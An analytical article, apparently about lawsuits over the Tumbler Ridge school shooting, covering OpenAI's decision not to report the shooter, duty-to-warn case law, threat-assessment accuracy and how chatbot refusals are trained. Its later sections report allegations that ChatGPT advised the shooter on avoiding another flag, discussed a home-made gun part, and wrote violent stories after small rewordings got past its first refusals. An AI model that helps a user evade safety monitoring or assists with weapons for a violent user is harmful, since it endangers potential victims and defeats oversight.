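The calculation only partly applies to the shooter's account. It describes software and reviewers screening the accounts of a billion people, and the shooter's account had already come through most of that process by the time OpenAI's staff reportedly debated it. Accounts that experienced staff debate are much rarer than flagged accounts, and their owners should be more likely to be dangerous.

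How much higher depends on how often OpenAI's staff wanted to report someone, which the company has not disclosed. If they urged a call to the police in thirty cases that year, OpenAI could have made all thirty calls with little burden on anyone, and the rarity of attackers would be a poor reason to refuse. If they urged it in thousands of cases, nearly all of them about people who never hurt anyone, the company's leaders had better reason to be sceptical of one more. The plaintiffs should be able to get the figure through discovery.

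In its public explanation, OpenAI cites its "credible and imminent" threshold, not the rarity of real threats. The two are related because a strict threshold reduces false positives, but that rarity doesn't determine how strict the threshold should be. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so it presumably considers the extra false alarms acceptable.

A reviewer can also think that a user will probably never attack anyone and still report the user to the police. If a reviewer had put the chance that the shooter would attack a school at one in fifty, for example, most people would still have wanted the police to know.

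### What researchers have measured

The best evidence would come from following a large group of chatbot users, including many who wrote about violence but never acted on it, and counting how often a detection method was right. No company or research group appears to have published such a study. Barez's statement that current models cannot reliably identify real threats is an expert's judgement and doesn't include an error rate. The technology is also changing quickly, and newer models may be much better at interpreting a year of someone's chats than the classifiers of 2025 were.

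Accuracy figures for threat-detection software can be misleading. Researchers typically test the software on messages that people have already labelled as threatening or harmless, so a high score means that it agrees with the labellers. It may still be unable to identify the people who will act.

Studies of actual attackers have the opposite weakness, because there are so few attackers to study. In 2015 Yair Neuman and colleagues compared texts by six school shooters with 6,056 texts by other men. The shooters' writing scored higher on measures of narcissism, humiliation and revenge. But with only six shooters, catching one more or one fewer changes the success rate by 17 percentage points, which is too imprecise for setting a threshold for a billion users.

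Professionals who have much more than text to go on also make many mistakes. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples, covering almost 25,000 people, to see how well structured questionnaires predict violence and other offending. Most of the people were psychiatric patients or prisoners, groups in which violence is common. In the typical sample, 41% of those whom a violence questionnaire rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently. Among ordinary chatbot users, such ratings would be wrong far more often, for the reason explained in the worked example.

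The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually produce some numbers, because it requires large online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error rate and refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data. Even a precise figure would only measure how often the software was right that a user had broken a rule. The shooter's case would count as a success by that measure, because she had broken the rules and OpenAI correctly banned her for it.

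Better software may still be unable to identify some future attackers. Nobody has established when the shooter decided to attack. If she had not decided by June 2025, her messages could not have revealed a plan, only signs that she might one day make one.

### What threat assessors can find out

Threat assessment means using many sources of information about a person to judge whether they are moving towards violence. Schools, police forces and employers have teams for it, usually with training in mental health and law enforcement. Besides reading what the person has written, these teams can talk to parents and teachers, check for guns in the house, look up earlier police visits and come back a month later to see whether things have improved.

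Much of the work starts with "leakage", practitioners' term for signs of intent that a person reveals beforehand. A 2002 US Secret Service report on 37 American school attacks found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning something. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. A system that searches for explicit threats would therefore have missed most of these attackers, while a classmate who knew the attacker might have noticed something wrong.

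Attackers often leak their intentions beforehand, but that doesn't mean most people who leak become attackers. The Secret Service studied the earlier behaviour of people who had already carried out an attack. A company has to judge from a violent message whether the writer will attack, and many people who write such messages are fantasising, joking or asking for help.

Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones about "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person dwells on violence while a chatbot supplies information and validation. Another practitioner had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots. These cases were chosen because they were alarming, so they cannot show how often talking to a chatbot about violence leads to an attack. Such conversations could also help prevent attacks, because people may reveal more to a chatbot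 than they would post on social media.

Herberhold's article describes details that a fuller assessment of the shooter might have included. On Reddit, she had posted a photograph of herself with a gun and written that she was lonely, that she had set fire to her home while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and that she had recently left a psychiatric unit. Her mother had publicised her YouTube channel about hunting and firearms. Herberhold also believes the shooter probably belonged to the "true crime community", an online fandom around mass killers.

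Herberhold writes that most of the fandom is not dangerous. She divides its members into "romanticizers", who have crushes on killers but do not want more violence; "idolizers", who imitate killers' looks and writing and may want to attack but lack the capability; and "identifiers", who feel able to carry out an attack. She puts the shooter in the last group. She writes that no single sign is enough to place someone there, and that practitioners should look for a cluster of signs. She based the groups on more than three years of watching these communities, but she classified the shooter only after the attack. She does not report how often her method would misclassify people who have not attacked anyone.

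The Reddit posts were public, so OpenAI could have seen some of this if it had known whose account it was reading. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said his team researches where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to carry out a threat. Several of his staff used to work in law enforcement. So a company can do part of a threat assessment if it hires people with the right experience. Kitson reported that Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compared AI companies with therapists, who are licensed and trained to assess threats, and said the companies lack that expertise and professional accountability.

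A company still cannot interview a mother or search a police database. Marple says it should leave the police to decide whether a threat is credible. The company would then only need to recognise that somebody with more information should look at the case. The RCMP, which had been to the shooter's home before, had a lot more. But this approach would produce more reports, and German warned that police can do little with those that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

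### Two reports to the police, and the missing totals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to American police in 2026, and both cases remained uncertain afterwards. In the first, a man claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local newspaper he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged.

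About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she told it she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa (2026), the founder of an AI consultancy, describes both cases in the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* and objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either report.

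Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, which is more than OpenAI says it found in the shooter's messages. It is still unclear whether either of them meant it. The man's explanation may be true, but he could have told a reporter the same thing after a police visit even if he had been serious. The lack of an attack doesn't prove that a threat was empty, because the report may have prevented one. False positives are therefore hard to count, even afterward. Anthropic also took almost four days to report the man, which would have given him plenty of time to act if he had been serious.

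Reports like these seem rare but increasing. The Florida conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), summarising a Tom's Hardware article.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is more than twelve times the number of police reports in the worked example, in half the time, so a large volume of reports does not by itself stop a company from reporting. But deciding what to report is easier with child abuse material, because the images are illegal in themselves and software can recognise copies of known ones, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next.

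The page also counts government requests for users' data. It lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten. The totals cover only cases in which the authorities approached the company, so they do not show how often OpenAI went to the police on its own initiative. The page does not give the number of accounts flagged or reported for violence. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of all activity, but with 800 million users, that could mean a few thousand people or several hundred thousand.

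## Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to warn, if Judge Corley applies the existing cases as other judges have. But no court is known to have decided whether an AI company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. The plaintiffs also have an unusual fact on their side, which is that OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's messages and acted on them.

No statute required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, so the plaintiffs have to base the duty on negligence law. In California, a judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. If Judge Corley finds no duty, the main negligence claim fails even if every reviewer thought the shooter was dangerous.

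### Why the law lets bystanders stay silent

California and British Columbia both inherited the common law, the rules that English judges built up case by case. Under those rules, nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person. If a man overhears a murder plot in a bar and doesn't call the police, he has behaved terribly, but the victim's family can't sue him, even if calling would have been easy.

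The rule applies only to failures to help. People who create a danger or make one worse have to take reasonable care. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain about OpenAI's silence in June 2025, which was a failure to help, and about ChatGPT's replies, which may have added to the danger.

The main exception to the rule is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. A jailer has such a relationship with a prisoner, and a school has one with its pupils. In Regents v. Superior Court (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students during classes. The case arose after a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory.

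The same court set out the order of the analysis in Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), a suit by young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. A judge first looks for a special relationship or some other source of a duty to protect, and only then considers policy factors, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would be. Those factors can limit a duty but can't create one. The athletes said the U.S. Olympic Committee could have forced the sport to adopt better protections, but they lost against the Committee because it had no special relationship with them or with the coach.

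Brown makes the Tumbler Ridge families' case harder. Their powerful argument that one telephone call was a tiny burden compared with eight lives belongs to the second step. At the first step, they have to rely mostly on OpenAI's relationship with the shooter, because the company had no particular tie to the pupils or teachers.

### The Tarasoff case

The leading case on that kind of relationship is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, was an outpatient at the university's hospital. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff.

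Moore decided, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, that Poddar should be committed for observation. He told the campus police and then wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The hospital's director of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, had copies of it and Moore's notes destroyed, and ordered staff not to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. In October, after her return, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

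Her parents sued the therapists, the police officers and the university. The trial court dismissed the case, so California's supreme court had to take the parents' allegations as true and decide whether any of the defendants had owed their daughter a duty, much as Corley must do now.

The court first ruled in 1974 that the therapists had a duty to warn. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced that with a duty to protect. Therapists must take reasonable care to protect a foreseeable victim when they decide, or should have decided by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else, depending on the case.

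The therapists objected that nobody can predict violence reliably and that patients would stop confiding in them. The majority accepted that both problems were real but thought the risk to life outweighed them. It wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The police officers escaped liability because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

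Moore called the police, as the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, but his employer could still be liable because nobody warned the victim. A superior also overruled the staff, as OpenAI's leaders allegedly did.

### How courts and legislatures narrowed the duty

Four years later, in Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the same court limited the duty in a way that could decide the Tumbler Ridge cases. A county had released a violent young offender to his mother's home, although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, the neighbourhood's parents or the offender's mother. The court disagreed, because the offender had threatened a large group and no identifiable person.

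The state's legislature went further in 1985 and passed a statute shielding therapists from liability unless a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". According to law professor Anat Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), a 2013 amendment made clear that the duty is to protect, and a therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

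Most other states have accepted some version of the duty. Lior counts 29 that impose one, 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four with no such rule. The details vary a lot. In Volk v. DeMeerleer (2016), a patient had killed a former girlfriend and one of her sons without telling his psychiatrist that he meant to. Washington's supreme court held that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to any foreseeable victim.

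Under California's narrower version of the duty, the families could lose even if Corley treated OpenAI exactly like a therapist. If the shooter had been seeing a licensed psychiatrist in San Francisco in June 2025 and had described several days of gun violence without saying whom she wanted to shoot, the psychiatrist would probably have had no legal duty to call anyone.

The plaintiffs' case would therefore be stronger if the shooter had named her old school in the first account. They could then argue that its 191 pupils and their teachers were identifiable victims, a much smaller group than the children of a Californian neighbourhood. Nothing published so far shows that she did. The plaintiffs could also point out that the 1985 statute protects only psychotherapists, and OpenAI insists that it isn't one. But the defendant in Thompson was a county, so the limit set in that case applies well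 beyond therapy.

### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

Mark Stacey's filing of 29 October contains the fullest reported argument that OpenAI can be held to a duty to warn. He relied on the therapist-like role that he said ChatGPT played for some users, including the shooter, McIntyre reported. The idea dates from the start of the litigation, when the claim that Gebala's mother filed in British Columbia in March described the chatbot as the shooter's pseudo-therapist, according to Law360 Canada.

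OpenAI replied in its November motion that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law". This is true, and Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988) gives it legal weight. In that case, the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's supreme court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to get him professional help, even though they knew he was suicidal and did some of the same work as a therapist.

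Stacey can answer that the court in Nally was reluctant to burden people who offer comfort for free, and that the state deliberately exempts clergy from licensing. OpenAI, by contrast, sells a commercial product. Still, Nally makes it hard to win by arguing only that the shooter used ChatGPT as a therapist.

Legal scholars have mostly been doubtful too. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that under current law a chatbot does not have a therapist's special relationship with the user, so it is difficult to hold a company like OpenAI liable for not alerting the police, Kitson reported. As Chinmayi Sharma pointed out, therapists have training, licences and strict legal standards, while AI companies have none of these, which also helps OpenAI at this stage. In Tarasoff, the court measured therapists against the standards of their profession. No such profession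 exists for people who review chatbot conversations, so a judge would have little guidance in deciding what a reasonable reviewer does.

But her comparison could also hurt OpenAI. A company that takes on judging who is dangerous without licensed staff might be expected to refer difficult cases to someone qualified, because its lack of expertise is a reason to distrust all its predictions, including that a user is harmless.

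The plaintiffs' better argument is about OpenAI's employees. According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account believed the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. About a dozen employees reportedly joined the debate, but these two are said to have read the account. On this view, it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT resembles a therapist. Unlike the man in the bar, people at OpenAI read what the shooter had written, formed a judgement about her and closed her account because of it.

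A judge would still ask why reading someone's messages creates a relationship with them. Knowing about a danger isn't enough, or the man in the bar would be liable. Californian courts often ask how much control the defendant had over the dangerous person. In Barenborg v. Sigma Alpha Epsilon (2019), an appeals court found that a national fraternity had no duty to protect a guest at a local chapter's party, because it could punish the chapter afterwards but couldn't monitor and control what it did from day to day. OpenAI was in a similar position, because it could block the shooter from using ChatGPT but couldn't control what she did in Tumbler Ridge.

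Tarasoff fits badly with a strict requirement of control, since a psychologist can't control what an outpatient does between sessions. Moore had private knowledge of a danger because Poddar, his patient, confided in him. OpenAI had somewhat similar knowledge, though the shooter was confiding in software and may not have expected anyone to read what she typed.

Lior, who teaches at Drexel University, thinks that in one respect warning is easier for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns someone breaks a strong duty of confidentiality, whereas a chatbot company has promised its users much less. She calls this a rare case in which weak online privacy could help public safety. Her argument may stop applying, because Altman has called for conversations with AI to be protected like conversations with a therapist. If they were, OpenAI would face the same conflict that therapists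 do.

Her doubts are about expertise, false alarms and scale. A therapist has a limited number of patients, while a chatbot company holds the private conversations of many millions of people, and a broad duty could push it to monitor all of them more closely. Kitson reported that Chinmayi Sharma also warns that biased training data could make monitoring software flag members of minority groups more often.

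Lior proposes a narrow duty that arises only after automated systems have flagged a conversation. She calls OpenAI's case "relatively straightforward" because software flagged the content and people then reviewed it. A duty limited to such cases would avoid most of the problem of scale, since OpenAI had already reviewed the content. It would not solve the problem of the unidentified victim, which Lior also raises. If Corley wants to extend Tarasoff, this version would probably be the easiest to defend on appeal. But federal judges applying state law are usually wary of extensions that the state's own courts have not made.

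### Negligent undertaking

The plaintiffs have another possible argument that doesn't require a special relationship. Someone who has no duty to help but starts to help anyway must use reasonable care. For example, if a woman on a beach shouts that she is going in to help a struggling swimmer, other people may stay where they are. If they do and she then changes her mind, the swimmer is worse off than if she had kept quiet.

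Californian courts follow a version of this rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI took on a service that it should have recognised as necessary for protecting other people, and that it performed the service carelessly. They would also have to prove that physical harm resulted, and establish at least one of the following:

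- OpenAI's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- OpenAI had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims.
- The harm happened because someone relied on OpenAI to do the job.

The first part of the claim looks promising. OpenAI ran software to find violent users, employed investigators to read their messages and had a test for when to call the police. It wouldn't need that test just to enforce its terms of service. The plaintiffs also allege that executives overruled the investigators, which they can use to argue that OpenAI was careless.

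OpenAI would probably reply that it had taken on much less than this. Courts hold a defendant only to what it undertook. In Artiglio v. Corning (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical because it had done early research on silicone for the company that later made the implants. California's supreme court held that Dow Chemical had not taken on responsibility for the implants' safety by doing that research. OpenAI could similarly argue that it undertook only to refer credible and imminent threats, and that its reviewers found none.

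OpenAI's public statements don't settle whether it had a duty to warn. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. Michigan Public reported that by the time the families sued in April 2026, OpenAI had written in a new post that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, "we notify law enforcement". The later wording is much closer to a promise, but OpenAI published it eleven weeks after the attack, and even the earlier post came two months after the decision about the shooter.

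The bigger weakness concerns the three conditions. Courts decide whether carelessness increased a risk by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never offered to help. In Paz v. State of California (2000), developers had agreed to install traffic lights at a dangerous junction but had not finished when a motorcyclist crashed there. They were not liable, because the junction was no more dangerous than it had been before the agreement.

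OpenAI can make the same argument. If it had never scanned its users' chats, nobody at the company would have noticed the shooter in June 2025, and nobody would have called the RCMP. OpenAI's safety review may have failed to help Tumbler Ridge, but it is hard to see how the review left the town in greater danger than if there had been none.

The plaintiffs might argue that the ban made things worse because the shooter learned from it to hide, since ChatGPT reportedly advised her afterwards on avoiding another flag. They might also argue that OpenAI's internal process hindered other help. If the company told worried employees that only its leaders could contact the police, an employee who would otherwise have called them may have stayed silent. No such instruction has become public, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will surely ask about it if the case reaches discovery.

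Reliance is no easier to prove. The families and the local police didn't know that OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's account, so they can't have skipped any precaution because of it. The province says that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and promised to protect the public, but the province would need to identify something it did or didn't do because it believed those claims. As for the second condition, nobody else seems to have owed the victims a duty that OpenAI took over.

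Holding OpenAI liable because it looked at the account could also be bad policy, since a company that never looks would be safer from lawsuits. Lior worries about this incentive, although she expects courts to reject deliberate blindness once companies have clear evidence of serious harm. But the existing rule on undertakings gives courts little basis for holding a company liable if it never undertook anything.

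### A duty from ChatGPT's own replies

A person who helps to create a danger, even innocently, can have a duty to stop it from hurting someone. For example, a driver whose lorry sheds its load on a dark road can't just drive on. If ChatGPT's replies before the ban had strengthened the shooter's interest in mass killing, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had a duty to reduce the risk, and that calling the police was the obvious way to do it.

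In the California case Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court held the station liable, without requiring a special relationship, because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. It also rejected the station's free-speech defence.

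Timing weakens this argument. The most damaging replies published so far, about the home-made gun part, date from September 2025, after the ban, so they can't have given OpenAI a duty to call the police in June. They might support a later duty, but the company says it didn't know about the second account. To show a duty in June, the plaintiffs need replies from the first account, and press reports have not always made clear which account a reply came from.

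OpenAI can cite Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from another user he had met there. The site had recommended groups and sent him notifications, but the court stressed that those features were neutral tools for passing on what other people wrote. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the decision is less useful to OpenAI than it would be to a social network.

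### What courts have done in similar cases

The nearest thing to a ruling on an AI company's duty of care comes from a Florida case about harm to a user. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as, among other things, "a licensed psychotherapist", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway reasoned that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the product, an argument that resembles Weirum more than Tarasoff. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

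Garcia's case gives little support to the claim that OpenAI should have called the RCMP. Setzer was a customer whom the chatbot had allegedly harmed directly, while the Tumbler Ridge families argue that OpenAI owed a duty to people who may never have used ChatGPT, based on what someone else typed into it.

A suit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 is much closer on the facts. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed it. She says a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported these claims and her allegation that OpenAI warned none of the people named.

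Doe has two advantages over the Tumbler Ridge families. The chats allegedly identified targets, which could satisfy Thompson. She also complained to OpenAI herself, and says the company acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". If she didn't take other precautions because of that answer, she has the reliance the families lack.

In a complaint quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), her lawyers also argued that OpenAI has a duty not to "provide, restore, or continue access to ChatGPT" for users it knows, or should know, are likely to cause harm with it. This resembles negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a drunk person. The rule doesn't require a special relationship, and it would have helped the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if OpenAI had left the shooter's first account open. Because OpenAI closed that account, the plaintiffs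 would have to prove that the company should have found the second one.

So far Doe has won only early orders. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that Judge Kahn kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. Her lawyer Jay Edelson, who also represents the Tumbler Ridge families, praised the ruling. Neither order decided whether OpenAI had owed her a duty to warn.

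OpenAI also faces a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, in the federal court where the Tumbler Ridge cases are pending. The company asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was under way in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he refused in April. According to Courthouse News, he accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", but he was talking about the rules for parallel lawsuits, not the duty to warn.

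OpenAI has made its most similar argument in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, brought by a woman who says that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's plans, because its employees had read the shooter's messages and allegedly predicted violence. If OpenAI wins in Florida, the families would therefore still have some room to argue that their case is different, and Corley would not have to follow the ruling anyway.

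Lior also cites a father's suit against Google over the suicide of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If no one at Google read the flagged chats, a court would have to decide whether a flag from software counts as knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can avoid that question for the shooter's first account, though perhaps not for the second.

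### California's law or British Columbia's?

If the cases stay in San Francisco, Corley may have to choose whose negligence law applies. Under California's rules, a judge first asks whether the two laws differ on the issue. If they do, the judge considers whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, the judge picks the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied.

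OpenAI asked for the cases to be heard in British Columbia, saying they would overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices", according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Two months later it relied on California's rules about psychotherapists to argue that it had no duty to warn. The company is entitled to argue both, but it evidently doesn't expect California law on this issue to hurt its case.

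California's supreme court has tended to apply the law of the place where people were hurt. In McCann v. Foster Wheeler (2010), it applied an Oklahoma time limit to a Californian's claim because he had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma. In Bernhard v. Harrah's Club (1976), a Nevada casino had served alcohol to Californians who then injured a motorcyclist in California. The court applied California's law, which made the casino liable, even though Nevada's law did not. The families could use Bernhard if British Columbia's law turned out to be more favourable to them, since OpenAI sought customers there just as the casino sought them in California.

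The argument for applying California law is that OpenAI's employees were in California when they reviewed the account and decided whether to call the police. A state has an interest in how its own companies behave, and a rule about when to call the police is meant to guide the people making that decision.

Canadian negligence law also imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. The leading case is Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), in which a guest left a house party drunk and crashed into another car, paralysing a teenager. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty of care. It described three situations in which Canadian courts had required people to act: when the defendant invites others into a risk it has created or controls, when it supervises someone vulnerable, as a parent or teacher does, and when it runs a public or commercial enterprise that carries responsibilities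 to the public.

The third situation gives the plaintiffs an argument that California's cases support less clearly. Canadian courts use it to hold bars responsible when drunk customers injure other road users, even if the victims couldn't have been identified in advance. The plaintiffs could argue that a company profiting from a chatbot has a similar responsibility for users it knows to be dangerous. OpenAI would answer that a bar supplies the alcohol that makes its customer dangerous, which again raises the question of what ChatGPT told the shooter.

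Canadian judges also seem less strict about requiring an identifiable victim. In Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto Police (1998), an Ontario court held the police liable for not warning women in one neighbourhood about a serial rapist who climbed in from balconies. The police did not know which woman he would attack next, but they knew what sort of flat he chose and where. Because the police have a public duty to protect people, the ruling is hard to apply to a software company.

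Smith v. Jones (1999), a British Columbia case, helps clarify the meaning of "imminent". A psychiatrist examining an accused man for his defence lawyer learned that the man planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, even though solicitor-client privilege is about the strongest confidentiality in Canadian law. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence, but said the urgency could relate to some time in the future. OpenAI's test uses similar language, though OpenAI may have meant something narrower by it. However, the ruling only permits disclosure, and the court did not decide whether the psychiatrist could have been sued for keeping quiet.

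No Canadian court is known to have applied any of these cases to an AI company. A judge would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether OpenAI and the victims had a close enough connection, and then whether wider policy reasons should prevent a duty. The connection would be the hardest part to establish, as in California, because OpenAI knew something about the shooter but nothing about the people she killed.

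British Columbia's law could matter more to the thirty plaintiffs who were at the school, most or all of whom were not shot. Law360 Canada reported that the March claim included Gebala's sister, who was in the lockdown and allegedly developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Since Saadati v. Moorhead (2017), Canadian plaintiffs have been able to recover for a serious and lasting mental injury without a psychiatric diagnosis, but they must first establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

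The families may therefore do best if the court applies British Columbia's looser approach to duty and California's more generous damages rules. California courts can do this in principle because they choose the applicable law separately for each issue, but a judge might be reluctant to give plaintiffs a combination that neither place would give its own residents.

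## Can ChatGPT be treated as a defective product?

ChatGPT could count as a product in court, since a federal judge in Florida has let product claims proceed against the maker of a similar chatbot. Proving that it was defective would be harder. The plaintiffs say OpenAI made ChatGPT more dangerous in May 2024, but OpenAI's published rules support only part of that account.

### What OpenAI changed in May 2024

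Gebala's lawyers argue that ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss violence. They say OpenAI dropped that safeguard to keep people chatting when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the new model validated users and sustained their fixations.

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to decline requests for content that "promotes or glorifies violence". But if a user asked about genocide or terrorist attacks, it could describe the arguments of "historical people and movements", as long as it didn't argue for such things itself. It is therefore too strong to say that the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse violent content "outright". A story celebrating a school shooting would have broken the 2022 rules, while a factual question about a past shooting probably would not.

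On 8 May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI published the *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its rules for how its models should behave. It told the models to "assume best intentions" and to keep refusals to a sentence, so the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI wanted a trusting chatbot. But it also told the models not to help with illegal activity or produce extreme gore.

One line in the draft looks especially useful to the plaintiffs: "The assistant should not change or quit the conversation." Jay Edelson's firm had already relied on it in Raine v. OpenAI, a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025. Edelson told TIME the change was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The line fits Raine better than this case, because it comes from a passage on mental health that also told the model to encourage people to seek support.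 It could still have applied to some of the shooter's chats, since she reportedly described mental health problems.

Gebala's lawyers also appear to have one date wrong. In the complaint, they link May 2024 to a rule that ChatGPT should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" when deciding whether to refuse, but that wording is in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The mistake may not matter much, because the later rule was in place well before OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's first account.

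The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was current at the time of that review. It includes an example in which a user writes, "I want to shoot someone." The preferred reply suggests talking to someone trusted or getting professional support, and OpenAI marks a bare refusal as having "minor issues". The complaint cites this example but leaves out the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, which offers advice on getting a gun. The full example shows that OpenAI preferred conversation to refusal but prohibited practical help with a shooting.

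None of these documents proves how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The company wrote in the 2024 draft that it had "not yet used" the rules in that form, although parts came from documents it had used in training. The plaintiffs will need the actual training instructions, which they could request in discovery.

An expert could also test the claim using the shooter's logs. Her chats began before GPT-4o's release, so the expert could compare how often ChatGPT refused similar violent requests before and after the change. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that her requests may have become more extreme as she got older.

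OpenAI gives a different reason for loosening its rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 version, it wrote that it wanted people to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" while it kept guardrails against real harm. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not revenue. These statements don't rule out the motive Edelson alleges, because a company can want both satisfied users and more of their time.

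### How a model learns to refuse

ChatGPT learned its refusals through training rather than having them programmed line by line. OpenAI explained in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that its models "are not explicitly programmed" and learn from a broad range of data. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage, it may continue a violent story as readily as a recipe.

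People then compare several answers to the same request and rate them according to written rules, as *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes. OpenAI typically trains a second program to predict those ratings and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. If raters consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a shooting, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

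ChatGPT learned from examples, so it has no exact boundary between a request for help with an attack and a request for a crime story. A small change of wording can change which of the two it treats a request as. That may be why ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter violent stories after first refusing to.

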